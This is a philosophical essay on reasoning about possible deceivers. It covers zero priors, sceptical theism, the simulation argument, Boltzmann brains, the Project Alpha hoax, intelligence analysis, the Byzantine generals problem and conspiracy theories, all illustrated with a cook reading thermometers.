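If the probability of a deceiver were exactly zero, "C unless D" would be no more probable than C, so the qualifier would add nothing to any conclusion. Pascal's mugger would also be unable to sway someone who assigned that probability, because zero multiplied by any finite number of days of misery is zero.

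If the cook gave a deceiver zero probability, she could never change her mind, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. Suppose a voice in the kitchen tells her it has been controlling her experience. It stops the flame mid-flicker, turns the boiling water to ice when she asks, and names every twenty-digit number she thinks of. Suppose all this is 10<sup>15</sup> times as probable if the voice is telling the truth as it is otherwise. If her prior odds against such a being were a trillion to one, the odds are now 1,000 to 1 in its favour. If her prior was zero, her probability is still zero, and she must keep explaining what she sees by drugs, conjurors or coincidence, whatever the voice does next.

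The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule against priors of zero after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule allows zero only for what is logically impossible. Huemer accepts that the vat hypothesis has a probability above zero, even given all our evidence. Schwarz would give simulation scenarios a probability of zero only if no computer program could generate experiences, because the scenarios would then be impossible. He thinks they are probably possible, so he gives them a very low probability instead of zero.

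There is an exception when the possibilities form a continuous range. A dart thrown at random has probability zero of hitting any exact point, though it will hit one. A being that could hold the column at any height might likewise have probability zero of choosing any one exact height. The cook still can't rule out such a being, because the probability that one is holding the column somewhere near 80 can be well above zero.

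An inquirer loses less by assigning zero probability to a deceiver who will never give itself away, because no future experience could have revealed it to her anyway. But she would still be claiming to be certain that it doesn't exist, and simplicity, indifference and the needs of inquiry give her at most a reason to think it unlikely or to ignore it.

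## Theories that themselves make deception or illusion likely

Peirce wanted a positive reason before doubting anything, and Newton wanted new phenomena before allowing an exception. A theory that people accept on ordinary grounds could provide such a reason. Some theories about God, future computers and the long-term fate of the universe seem to imply that we may well be badly misled, although the people who hold them did not set out to defend scepticism. A cook who accepts one of these theories can't simply tell her guest that nothing suggests her experience is misleading.

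### A God with unknown reasons

William Rowe's 1979 argument for atheism uses the example of a fawn trapped in a forest fire. We can think of no reason that would justify God in letting it suffer, so there is probably no such reason. Since God would not permit pointless suffering, there is probably no God. Sceptical theists deny that our failure to think of a reason makes it probable that there is none. Someone looking into a garage from the street can rule out elephants but not insects. Sceptical theists think God's reasons may be as hard for us to spot as the insects. Stephen Wykstra, who started this line of reply, compared our understanding of God's purposes to a one-month-old baby's understanding of its parents'.

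*Sceptical theism and divine lies* (Wielenberg 2010) applies the same reasoning to lying. If our failure to think of a reason for the fawn's suffering doesn't show that God has none, the same is true of our failure to think of a reason for him to lie. A Christian who believes in eternal life only because God has promised it would then not know that the promise is true.

God might have a good reason to lie and still not act on it. Law (2014), in *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed*, therefore considers only reasons on which God would certainly act. Rowe already assumes that such reasons exist, since he takes for granted that God would prevent pointless suffering. Aaron Segal, who disputes Wielenberg's argument in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011), suggests that believers may have other grounds for trusting God's word, such as the fact that most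 assertions are true. Law replies that such general grounds no longer help once we have a particular reason to doubt the speaker.

Law extends the argument to the senses in *The Pandora's Box Objection to Skeptical Theism* (2015). In his example, you see an orange on a table, then learn that a man called Olly drew a ball from an urn before you looked. If the ball was black, he projected a perfect hologram of an orange, and otherwise he put out a real one. You have no idea what proportion of the balls were black. Law thinks you no longer know there is an orange in front of you, and that people who believe in a God whose reasons are unknown to us are in the same position about everything they see.

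Michael Bergmann, a leading sceptical theist, answers that we know by common sense that we have hands, and can infer that God, if he exists, had no overriding reason to deceive us about them. But the parallel inference fails in Olly's case. You can't look at the orange, conclude that it is real and infer that Olly's ball wasn't black, because the story about Olly has given you a reason to distrust what you see. Descartes's claim that all deception comes from some defect doesn't help much either. Thomas Hobbes objected at the time that doctors who deceive the sick for the sake of their health commit no fault.

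In *We are Not in the Dark*, Perry Hendricks denies that sceptical theism gives anyone a reason like the one in the story about Olly. He asks us to suppose that Mount Baker is the tallest mountain in the universe and that a tour guide tells a visitor so. The visitor can know it on the guide's word, although she has seen too few mountains to judge for herself. Likewise, someone whose senses work properly can know that there is an orange on the table, and therefore that God had no sufficient reason to fake one, without knowing much about God's reasons in general.

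This reply works best for an externalist about knowledge. Whether it also reassures someone who wants to know how confident to be depends on what the theist says about probability. A theist who claims only that our failure to find a reason is poor evidence against there being one can still have other grounds for thinking that God is unlikely to deceive us. But if the theist says that nobody can estimate the probability that God deceives us, they can't say that it is low, and the comparison with Olly's urn seems fair.

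The same refusal to estimate causes another problem. Wilks (2009), in *Skeptical Theism and Empirical Unfalsifiability*, argues that sceptical theists can explain away any evidence against any claim about God by saying that God has an unknown strategy, or that he is a "benign deceiver" who has faked the evidence for our good. If a critic objects that God would be unlikely to choose such a strategy, sceptical theists can suggest that he has an unknown higher-level strategy for choosing strategies. Law recounts Wilks's example of an eccentric theist who believes that God made a young earth, with pink elephants on it and the sun orbiting it, and then gave us misleading evidence against all this. The natural answer, as when Huemer's argument is applied to Gosse, is that adding a cover-up to a hypothesis lowers its prior. Sceptical theists can't give this answer if they refuse to say how likely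 God is to do one thing rather than another.

Wielenberg has since withdrawn his claim that sceptical theism itself casts doubt on God's word. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg (2025) now bases that doubt on two other things. One is the vast amount of suffering that nobody can explain, which suggests that we generally have little idea why God does what he does. The other is God's record of deception in Christian scripture. For example, Wielenberg thinks Jesus misled his disciples by telling them that the end of the age would come within their generation. A customer may normally presume that a waiter hasn't poisoned her coffee, but not if he has poisoned other customers for reasons she can't understand. Wielenberg concludes that God's statements about the future are not a source of knowledge.

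This is closer to the positive reason Peirce asked for, because it relies on a record rather than a mere possibility. It should persuade only people who accept the record and Wielenberg's reading of it, which many Christians dispute. Even for those who accept both, a history of misleading predictions is weak evidence that someone has tampered with a thermometer.

### Simulated people

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of these claims is true:

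- Our species is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of advanced technology.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

If civilisations usually survived and ran many such simulations, simulated people with experiences like ours would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we should expect to be simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives a "substantial probability" to our being simulated but prefers not to name a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes estimates of roughly 20% to him and roughly 25% to David Chalmers.

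Bostrom denies that his simulation argument is a new version of Descartes's demon. He starts from the assumption that the world is much as we believe, rather than from doubt as Descartes does, and argues that what we know about computing should then lead us to revise some other belief. He agrees that a bare possibility is not a reason for serious doubt. If the universe held only a few brains in vats among a great many ordinary people, we would have no reason to worry about being a brain in a vat.

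The simulators also need not be deceivers. A historian who simulates our century to study its economy may not care what the cook believes about her water. If simulated people's beliefs about such things are false, which Chalmers denies, even her qualified conclusion is false, because the water isn't at 80 degrees and nobody is deliberately misleading her. Schwarz points out that a simulation might have nobody running it, since its computer could have formed by chance. The qualifier would apply to simulators who deliberately hid the truth, which Bostrom thinks they could do easily, for instance by editing the memories of anyone who noticed a fault.

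It is odd to infer that we are simulated from evidence about future technology. As Schwarz observes, if the evidence shows that simulated people will exist only in the future, it also shows that I am not one of them. Bostrom would answer that simulated people also believe they live before the first simulations. If everyone with that impression guessed that it was correct, almost all of them would be wrong. Chalmers's version of the argument, as Schwarz restates it, does not mention dates. It is somewhat probable that most beings with experiences like mine are simulated. If most are, I probably am too. So it is somewhat probable that I am simulated.

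Both versions need evidence about what proportion of people are simulated. Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that such evidence is hard to get. If the cook learned that people in her world had created billions of simulated people, this would show that most people are simulated, but only if her own world were unsimulated. Otherwise she would know little about how many people live in the unsimulated world or what they do.

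Thomas therefore asks what the cook should expect *if* she is not simulated. Suppose that in that case there is a 1% chance that her descendants will simulate a million people like her for every real one, and a 99% chance that they will simulate nobody. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. Thomas proves that the odds that she is simulated must be at least this expected ratio, here 10,000 to 1. The proof assumes that if simulated people outnumber real ones a million to one in some world, and she knows nothing else relevant, she must give a million times as much probability to being a simulated person there as to being a real one.

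The 1% applies on the supposition that she isn't simulated, and that matters a great deal. If she instead gives a 1% chance overall to a world with those simulations, and 99% to a world with none, the odds that she is simulated are only 1 to 99. Supposing that she is real then lowers the chance of the simulations to about one in 100 million, because nearly everyone in a world full of simulations is simulated. Thomas has a good reason for using the supposition, since our knowledge of computers is evidence about the ground level of reality only if we live there. But a cook who accepts the 1% on that supposition is committed to being almost certain overall that the world is full of simulations, which she may not have noticed when she agreed to so small a number.

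Some doubt that anyone would run the simulations. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that simulations inside simulations all draw on the same computers at the ground level. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is simulated would be safer not building any simulations with conscious inhabitants, because doing so would risk overloading those computers or provoking whoever controls them into switching the civilisation off. But Thomas's reasoning shows how widespread this caution would have to be, since even a 1% chance of enormously many simulations produced odds of 10,000 to 1.

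### Brains formed by chance

A gas spreads out through a box because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are spread out, or in physicists' terms, have high entropy. But the molecules move at random, so occasionally they will all gather in one half of the box. The probability of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is 1/1,024 for ten molecules and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. Small fluctuations into order are therefore vastly more common than large ones.

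In 1896 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that the universe we observe is a huge chance fluctuation in a larger universe that is otherwise completely disordered. Physicists use the term "Boltzmann brain" for a single brain that forms by chance, with false memories of a childhood. Such a brain is a far smaller fluctuation than a galaxy, so Boltzmann's proposal implies that these brains should be far more common than people who live on planets.

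Most physicists now suppose instead that the universe began in a highly ordered state and has become more disordered since. Chen explains that this does not by itself remove the problem, because if the universe lasts long enough after that order is gone, random fluctuations may produce many copies of us, and the smallest copies will again be the most common. Ordinary people exist only during the orderly period, whereas fluctuations could continue forever. It is not known whether our universe allows such fluctuations, which depends on whether the range of states available to it is finite or infinite.

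If the cook is a Boltzmann brain, there is no pan, and no being is misleading her. The claim "the water is at 80 degrees unless a being is deliberately misleading us" is then false, and she would need a different qualifier.

A cook who wonders whether she is a Boltzmann brain cannot find out by waiting, even though such a brain breaks up almost at once. If she waits ten seconds and the kitchen is still there, she has only a memory of having waited, and a brain could form with that memory too. *Realism about the external world* (2026) suggests that she is asking the wrong question, because she is neither the cook nor the brain but a "self state", a pattern of information that both of them represent. She can still ask what she will experience next. A state typical of ordinary observers would be followed by more ordinary experience, and one typical of Boltzmann brains by a sudden blaze of radiation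 as everything disintegrates. This makes the issue more precise, but if she expects ordinary experience to continue, she still needs a reason.

The cook's orderly experience might count against the cosmology itself, because most brains formed at random would experience something like Huemer's static. Suppose a theory implies that there are a billion such brains for every ordinary observer, and that one brain in a million has orderly experience. Orderly brains then outnumber ordinary observers by 1,000 to 1, but only about one observer in a million has orderly experience. If the cook may treat herself as a random draw from all observers, her orderly morning favours a theory without such brains by about a million to one. However, the usual arguments assume only that she is equally likely to be any observer *with her experience*. Someone could accept that assumption and deny that she is a random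 draw from all observers.

### Evidence that undermines itself

The physicist Sean Carroll makes a different objection, which he calls "cognitive instability". People believe the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains because of observations made with telescopes and in laboratories. If they are Boltzmann brains, they never learned of any such observations, so accepting the conclusion removes their reason for believing it.

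Schwarz states the problem in terms of probability. Let F be everything we think we know from physics, including that we live on a planet, and let B be the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain doesn't live on a planet, so P(F | B) = 0. The argument for B relies on a principle of indifference, which says that I am equally likely to be any observer with my experience. If F implies that most such observers are Boltzmann brains, the principle makes P(B | F) high. Schwarz concludes that we must either give F a low probability or reject the principle, and he rejects the principle.

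The conflict is sharper than that. If P(F | B) = 0, then F and B can't both be true, so:

P(B | F) = P(F and B) / P(F) = 0, provided that P(F) is above 0

Physics in this full sense can't make it even slightly probable that I am a Boltzmann brain, so anyone who argues that I am one must be relying on less than physics in this full sense.

They could rely on the laws alone. Let L be a set of laws under which brains with the cook's experience outnumber ordinary people who have it by a million to one. L doesn't specify where the cook lives, so L and B can both be true, and by the principle of indifference P(B | L) is about 0.999999. The difficulty is now her evidence for L. If she is a brain, her memories of what physicists have discovered are accidents and are not evidence about the laws. Many different laws would allow brains to form, so she should then give L no more credence than she would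 without any observations, say 0.01.

Suppose she tries to give L a credence of 0.9 because of physicists' findings. Then P(L and B) is 0.9 × 0.999999, or just under 0.9. Since P(B) can't exceed 1, P(L | B) must be at least that high, but it was supposed to be 0.01. So she can't hold all three of these views: that the evidence makes L very probable, that she is equally likely to be any observer with her experience, and that a brain's apparent memories are no evidence for L. Carroll would have her reject cosmologies like L. Schwarz would let her keep L and deny that she is as likely to be a brain as a cook, for the same reason he gives other sceptical scenarios a negligible prior.

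The simulation argument is less vulnerable to this objection. Bostrom reasons that if we are in a simulation, the last of his three claims is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and supports his conclusion that at least one of the three is true. This defends that conclusion, but not the further step of arguing from the same evidence that we probably are simulated. Thomas can take that step more safely by using the evidence only on the supposition that we are not simulated. Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right about simulated people's beliefs, believing in a simulation on empirical grounds may not be unstable.

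Where the objection succeeds, it shows that nobody could infer "I am probably a Boltzmann brain" from physics and then keep believing it on that basis. The conclusion could still be true, because a universe could be full of Boltzmann brains, some of which would go through Carroll's reasoning and wrongly decide that they were ordinary people.

Many cosmologists go further and count it against a theory that it predicts too many Boltzmann brains. Gel (2025), in *Who Knows! A Cartesian Response to the Evil-God Challenge*, defends a general principle behind this practice, that when all else is equal we should prefer the hypothesis that leads us less towards radical scepticism. If one theory gives our faculties a 95% chance of being radically unreliable and an equally good rival gives them a 5% chance, we should choose the rival. This is hard to fault as a rule for choosing what to work on, but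 Gel supports it partly by saying that nobody should want to make scepticism probable. Wanting a theory to be false is no evidence against it, just as wanting the fruit to be safe gave Wright's castaway no evidence that it was.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects the practice, arguing that the problem is not specific to cosmology. According to the paper, without an "inductive bias", meaning a prior preference for some patterns over others, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. As the eleven coin tosses showed, everyone who learns from experience already has such a bias. The number of brains may still matter, though. A preference for orderly worlds may lead the cook to accept a theory on which her world is orderly for a while and then produces brains forever. She then needs a further preference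 about which of its inhabitants she is, which is what Schwarz and the defenders of indifference disagree about.

Chen doubts that appeals to coherence can settle the matter. A sceptic could propose that we live in a larger fluctuation instead of being lone brains. Chen calls this larger fluctuation a "Boltzmann bubble" and considers it more believable because it disturbs fewer of our beliefs. A large enough bubble could contain the cook's kitchen and a working thermometer, though not the long history the kitchen seems to have had.

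Noticing the instability doesn't restore the cook's earlier confidence either. Suppose she finds an empty bottle beside her glass and reads on its label that the contents make people misread labels. If she trusts her reading, she has probably drunk something that makes it untrustworthy, but if she doesn't, she has lost her reason to suspect the bottle. She can't conclude from the label that she has been drugged, yet she would be rash to carry on as if she had read nothing. She can still ask a guest who hasn't had a drink to read the label. A cosmologist who wonders about Boltzmann brains can't get the data checked independently, because anyone who offered to do it might be part of the same false memory.

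## Human deceivers and how much deception inference can survive

A guest who hasn't had a drink can read the label for the cook because the contents of the bottle haven't affected him. Human deceivers nearly always leave somebody or something unaffected, because they have limited time and money and usually want something in particular. If the cook says "the water is at 80 degrees, unless my brother has tampered with the thermometer," her guest knows whom to ask and what to test. Her brother's record also gives her the special reason for doubt that Austin asked for.

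The possibility of human deceit also changes how we should treat impressive results. In 1882 the physicist William Barrett tested a clergyman's four teenage daughters and a servant girl, who said they could read thoughts. According to *Project Alpha* in The Skeptic's Dictionary, Barrett put the odds against their guessing five cards in a row at over 142 million to one. The investigators had looked for trickery and found none, and it took them six years to discover that the girls were cheating.

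Barrett's figure measures only how unlikely luck was to produce the guesses. Suppose he had initially given a probability of one in a thousand to the girls cheating without his noticing, and one in a million to their being telepathic. Suppose also that either would have made five correct guesses certain. After the guesses, cheating would be 1,000 times as probable as telepathy and about 142,000 times as probable as luck. As with Descartes's cipher, more successes would have counted further against luck but not against cheating. Barrett needed a test that a cheat would fail in order to make cheating less probable.

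### Project Alpha

In 1979 James McDonnell, chairman of an aircraft company, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 to set up a laboratory for psychical research. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, planned to study people who claimed to bend metal with their minds. His two star subjects, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, were magicians aged 17 and 18 who were secretly working with James Randi, a professional magician known for exposing psychics. They had suggested the hoax to Randi themselves, according to Lance Storm's prologue to *The Project Alpha Papers*, an archive Phillips assembled (2015).

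Randi had sent Phillips a list of precautions, which included putting only one object in front of a subject at a time, not letting subjects change the procedure, and having a conjuror watch. Randi offered to do this himself at his own expense, but Phillips was confident that he could manage without him. Randi wrote 22 warning letters, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983). He also told the two magicians to confess if anyone asked them directly whether they were faking. Randi said that nobody ever asked, but a university spokesman said that somebody had and that the magicians had not confessed.

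The Post reported more than 120 hours of experiments, and The Skeptic's Dictionary gives more than 160. Many of the tricks were simple.

| Test | What the magicians did | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff measured spoons and keys before and after a session. | They switched the paper tags, so that an object seemed to have changed shape. | One object at a time, with a permanent mark |
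| Edwards described pictures in stapled envelopes. | He took out the staples, looked, and put them back. | Keeping him in sight, or a seal that shows tampering |
| Keys bent inside other people's closed fists. | Edwards had bent a key while nobody was watching. | Keeping him away from the keys beforehand |
| A metal rod bent while lying in a plastic mould. | They bent it beforehand, held it so that it looked straight, and slowly turned it. | Checking its shape once it was in the mould |
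| Streaks of light appeared on film. | They lifted the lens cap and took pictures. | Keeping the camera out of their reach |

The envelope trick nearly exposed them. Working alone in a dark room, Edwards dropped a staple from the envelope and could not find it. He asked to feel the envelope once more and announced what was in it. He then tore it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple, and the researchers recorded a success.

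The two also climbed into the laboratory through a window at night and arranged strange effects for the staff to find in the morning. Stanley Krippner, a psychologist who was president of the Parapsychological Association when the hoax was revealed, tells this story in a 2016 review of *The Project Alpha Papers*. Phillips guessed what had happened and told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had fooled him. But he did not know about Randi and could see no real motive for such a trick, so he dropped the hypothesis and did not warn his staff.

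In August 1981 Phillips showed other parapsychologists a videotape of the pair, along with a tape of faked effects that Randi had supplied. The audience was sceptical, and Phillips heard a rumour that his subjects were tricksters. He then took Randi's advice and tightened the controls. The pair could no longer produce the effects he had seen for two years, and the laboratory stopped working with them in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983.

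Phillips objects that many accounts leave out these later experiments, in which no fraud occurred and no psychic effects appeared. His laboratory had called its early work exploratory and never claimed to have proved anything. He had avoided strict controls at the start so as not to miss a real effect, and Krippner quotes a letter in which Randi himself recommended beginning with loose controls and gradually tightening them. This is a fair defence of Phillips's plan, but the Post reported that he was at one point "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. Loosely controlled sessions could not justify that confidence, because teenagers who cheated would have produced the same results.

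After talking to Randi and hearing the rumour, Phillips added qualifiers such as "apparently" to his research report. They made the report more accurate but did not show whether the two could bend metal. "Unless they are switching the tags" would have been a more useful qualifier, because researchers could have checked it by permanently marking the metal objects.

Some people found a way to keep believing even when there was good evidence of cheating. Krippner and a colleague, William Braud, visited the laboratory in February 1982 and concluded that the two supposed psychics were part of a hoax. A member of staff told them that some psychics had cheated and still had real powers. That is possible, but if the powers appear only when cheating is possible, cheating is enough to explain the results.

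The government paper also defended a secret American programme on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. Its author reassured readers that a monitor was present, that the target stayed secret until the researchers had recorded all their data, and that the subjects were known to have "extremely high ethical standards". But Phillips had trusted his subjects completely too. The monitor and the secret target are better safeguards than the subjects' reputation, because they could expose a cheat whom everyone trusted.

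### Searching before dismissing

Intelligence analysts face deceivers with obvious motives and considerable resources. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter "Improving Intelligence Analysis", he advises analysts to list the possible explanations for what they see, which will often include deception by another country. They should not reject this hypothesis merely because they have no evidence for it, since a country that is hiding its intentions will also try to hide the evidence. They should reject it only with good cause, after examining it carefully.

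Heuer's advice conflicts less with Newton's reply to Cotes than it seems to. His analysts already have a reason to suspect deception, because governments often deceive their rivals and have a lot to gain by it. He also asks them only to keep the hypothesis on the list, not to believe it.

Some arithmetic shows why the search matters. Suppose an analyst gives a credence of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a neighbouring army is only pretending to withdraw. Suppose also that no search method would find signs of pretence if the withdrawal were real. Bayes' theorem then gives her credence after she has searched and found nothing.

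| How she looks | Chance of exposing a pretence | Credence in a pretence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She reads her usual reports. | 5% | 0.19 |
| She searches systematically. | 80% | 0.048 |
| She searches systematically twice, by independent methods. | 96% | 0.0099 |
| She searches for an omnipotent deceiver who leaves no trace. | 0% | 0.2 |

An analyst learns very little from finding no sign of deception in her usual reports, which is why Heuer warns against relying on its absence. She learns much more if she finds none after a serious search, because the search would probably have exposed a deception. But no search could expose an omnipotent deceiver, so she learns nothing when she looks for one and fails. Someone who applied Heuer's advice to Descartes's demon would keep it on the list of hypotheses forever without learning anything from it.

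Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning intelligence, concluded from past cases that experts may on occasion be as vulnerable to deception as novices (quoted in Bruce 2020). If so, analysts should be cautious about the table's figure of 80% for the share of pretences a search would expose. If the share were 30%, finding nothing would lower the credence in deception only from 0.2 to about 0.15.

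### Five thermometers and two liars

Sometimes people can reach a sound conclusion without finding out who is lying. Suppose the cook has five thermometers in the pan and knows that her brother controls at most two, but not which. The three he doesn't control read 79, 80 and 82. If she takes the average, he can make it whatever he likes. For example, he can raise it to 128.2 by setting his two to 200. She would do better to use the median, the middle reading when all five are in order.

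| Thermometers her brother controls | Honest readings | His readings | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79, 80, 82 | 200, 200 | 82 |
| 2 | 79, 80, 82 | 0, 0 | 79 |
| 2 | 79, 80, 82 | 0, 200 | 80 |
| 3 | 79, 80 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 79, 80 | 500, 500, 500 | 500 |

A deceiver who controls two of five thermometers cannot push the median outside the range of the honest readings. The median is third in order, so at least three of the five readings are at or below it. At most two of these are his, so at least one honest reading is at or below the median. For the same reason, at least one is at or above it. If he controls three thermometers, he can make the median any number he likes by setting all three to that number.

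The cook can't tell from the readings alone how many thermometers her brother could have rigged. If she sees 20, 20, 20, 79 and 80, he may have set three thermometers to 20, or set two to 79 and 80 while the water is at 20. She needs other evidence, such as knowing that he owns only two rigged thermometers or that he was alone in the kitchen for less than a minute.

### Generals who send messages

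The cook can see all five thermometers herself, but people who rely on one another's reports have a harder problem, because a liar can tell different people different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander orders the others to attack or retreat, and they tell one another what they heard. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal generals who receive orders must act alike, and if the commander is loyal they must do as ordered. When the messages are unsigned, no procedure can guarantee this unless there are more than three times as many generals as traitors.

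Three generals therefore can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose Ada commands Ben and Cal. She tells Ben to attack, but Cal tells him that she said to retreat. If Cal is lying, Ada is loyal and Ben must attack. If Cal is telling the truth, Ada is the traitor and gave them different orders. Ben can't tell which has happened, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Cal has to obey an order to retreat even if Ben reports an order to attack. So if Ada is the traitor and gives them different orders, Ben attacks and Cal retreats, although both are loyal. Further messages don't help, because the traitor can go on lying in the same way.

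A fourth general, Dot, solves the problem. Ben, Cal and Dot each tell the other two what Ada ordered, and each follows the majority of the three versions they have heard. If Ada is loyal and orders an attack but Cal lies about it, Ben and Dot each still have two votes for attacking. If Ada is the traitor and tells Ben and Cal to attack but Dot to retreat, the three report this honestly, so each counts two votes to one for attacking and they all attack. Withstanding two traitors takes at least seven generals, and withstanding 33 takes at least 100.

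The median needed only a majority of honest thermometers because everyone in the kitchen sees the same readings. If the cook's brother could make his two thermometers show 200 to her and 0 to her guest, they would get different medians, 82 for her and 79 for the guest, though both would be within the honest range.

Signatures that nobody can forge would let three generals cope with one traitor. Cal couldn't invent an order to retreat, because he couldn't sign it as Ada. If Ada signed two conflicting orders, Ben and Cal could show them to each other and do what they had agreed to do in that case.

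In all these cases, there is something the deceiver can't control. The brother can't tamper with three of the thermometers, and the traitor can't forge a signature or alter what loyal generals tell one another. An omnipotent deceiver controls every thermometer, every message and the cook's memory of what she read, so no rule for combining her evidence can protect her. A sceptic will rightly add that the cook knows her brother's limits only through her senses, so these results don't refute the sceptic. But they show that someone who trusts some of her sources can suspect others, even a large minority, without giving up her conclusions.

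### Conspiracies and the spread of distrust

Conspiracy theorists usually suspect human deceivers, but ones who control many sources. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a small group. He points out that conspirators are not omnipotent, since they would not need secrecy if nobody could stop them. He thinks we are sometimes right to believe in conspiracies, as with the Watergate and Iran-Contra scandals, and he asks where the unwarranted theories go wrong.

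Keeley's main example is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, which killed 168 people. Timothy McVeigh, who was convicted of the bombing, had driven away in a car without licence plates, which seemed too stupid for the man behind such a plot. Early news reports suggested that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had received a warning, and none of its staff were in the building when the bomb went off. On one theory, the bureau had been watching the bombers, failed to stop them, and framed McVeigh to hide its incompetence. This theory explains everything the official account explains, and the odd facts too. Keeley answers that even the best theory should not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

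Critics often complain that no evidence could refute a conspiracy theory. Keeley thinks this is unfair, because it is reasonable to expect misleading evidence if somebody powerful is trying to mislead you. The Watergate investigators might have given up too early if they had insisted on a theory that evidence could easily refute. He even says that evidence against a conspiracy theory can rightly count in its favour.

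Treating the FBI's clearing of the bureau as evidence of a cover-up goes too far. If that result makes a cover-up more probable, then, as with any experiment, the other possible results must on average make it less probable, and these include the FBI's accusing the bureau of a cover-up. Few conspiracy theorists would accept that. They can reasonably say that the FBI's report is worth little because a corrupt FBI would have cleared the bureau anyway, but then the report doesn't support a cover-up either.

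Keeley himself objects that protecting the theory requires distrusting more and more people. At first, the theorist accuses only a few people at the bureau of lying. When the FBI investigates and reports no cover-up, the theorist has to accuse the FBI too, and then the journalists who must have found out and kept quiet. But most of what anyone knows comes from other people; few of us have checked for ourselves that the platypus is a mammal. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson's remark that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths in the Holocaust could deceive us about anything, including whether the Second World War took place.

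The thermometer example shows why this growth matters. A theorist who thinks two of five sources are corrupt can still learn from the other three. A theorist who thinks three are corrupt can no longer rely on the median, and one who thinks all five are corrupt has given the conspirators the powers of Descartes's demon. That theorist can't explain why the odd facts about McVeigh's car are reliable, since they came from the same police and newspapers. Each new conspirator also lowers the theory's prior probability, as added details did with Huemer's narrow deceiver.

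Large conspiracies should also be harder to keep secret. Keeley doubts that every member of the bureau in Oklahoma would have kept the secret even from a lover or a relative. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that it stays secret for a year is then 0.90 with ten people, 0.37 with a hundred, and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. Even the small conspiracy behind Project Alpha leaked. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi overheard two of Randi's colleagues discussing it, and the news reached Phillips as a rumour.

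Karl Popper also doubted the power of conspirators. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he accepted that conspiracies occur but thought few succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. Charles Pigden criticised Popper's view in 1995. A conspiracy can mislead the public for years without achieving everything its members want.

The best reply to Keeley is that some conspiracies are real, large and well hidden. His 1999 list of popular conspiracy theories included the claim that the National Security Agency (NSA) recorded all transatlantic communications. That claim may have been too sweeping, but Philosophy Talk's *Conspiracy Theories* notes that the agency did secretly monitor millions of people for more than ten years. Keeley had written that anyone who thought an explosive secret could stay hidden for any length of time did not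 understand modern bureaucracies. This argument from leaks is weaker than he thought. If each person's yearly chance of talking is one in 100,000 rather than one in 100, a thousand people have about a 90% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Nobody knows the true figure, which surely varies with what people believe about their work and what they risk by talking.

Some philosophers conclude that we must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, and that the record of real conspiracies can count in favour of a new theory. This is sensible when the record concerns the same people or institution, but it doesn't help someone who will accept no evidence of innocence.

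Even a confession may not convince everyone that they were deceived. Truzzi (1987), in *Zetetic Scholar*, describes how the scientist David Jones showed a fake perpetual-motion machine to enthusiasts and told them it was a hoax. One accused him of lying to protect his secret. A few researchers also went on believing that Shaw or Edwards had produced some real effects. Truzzi thinks they were mistaken but not irrational, because Randi had not explained every trick and the rest of us were taking the word of people who had admitted to deceiving others. He is right that the confession alone proves little, but the tightened experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on trusting the magicians.

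Someone could accept that the NSA was spying on people without believing that every newspaper and court was helping to hide it. Similarly, Nixon used the resources of his office to obstruct the Watergate investigation, but Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the Washington Post had an informant, "Deep Throat", whom he did not control.
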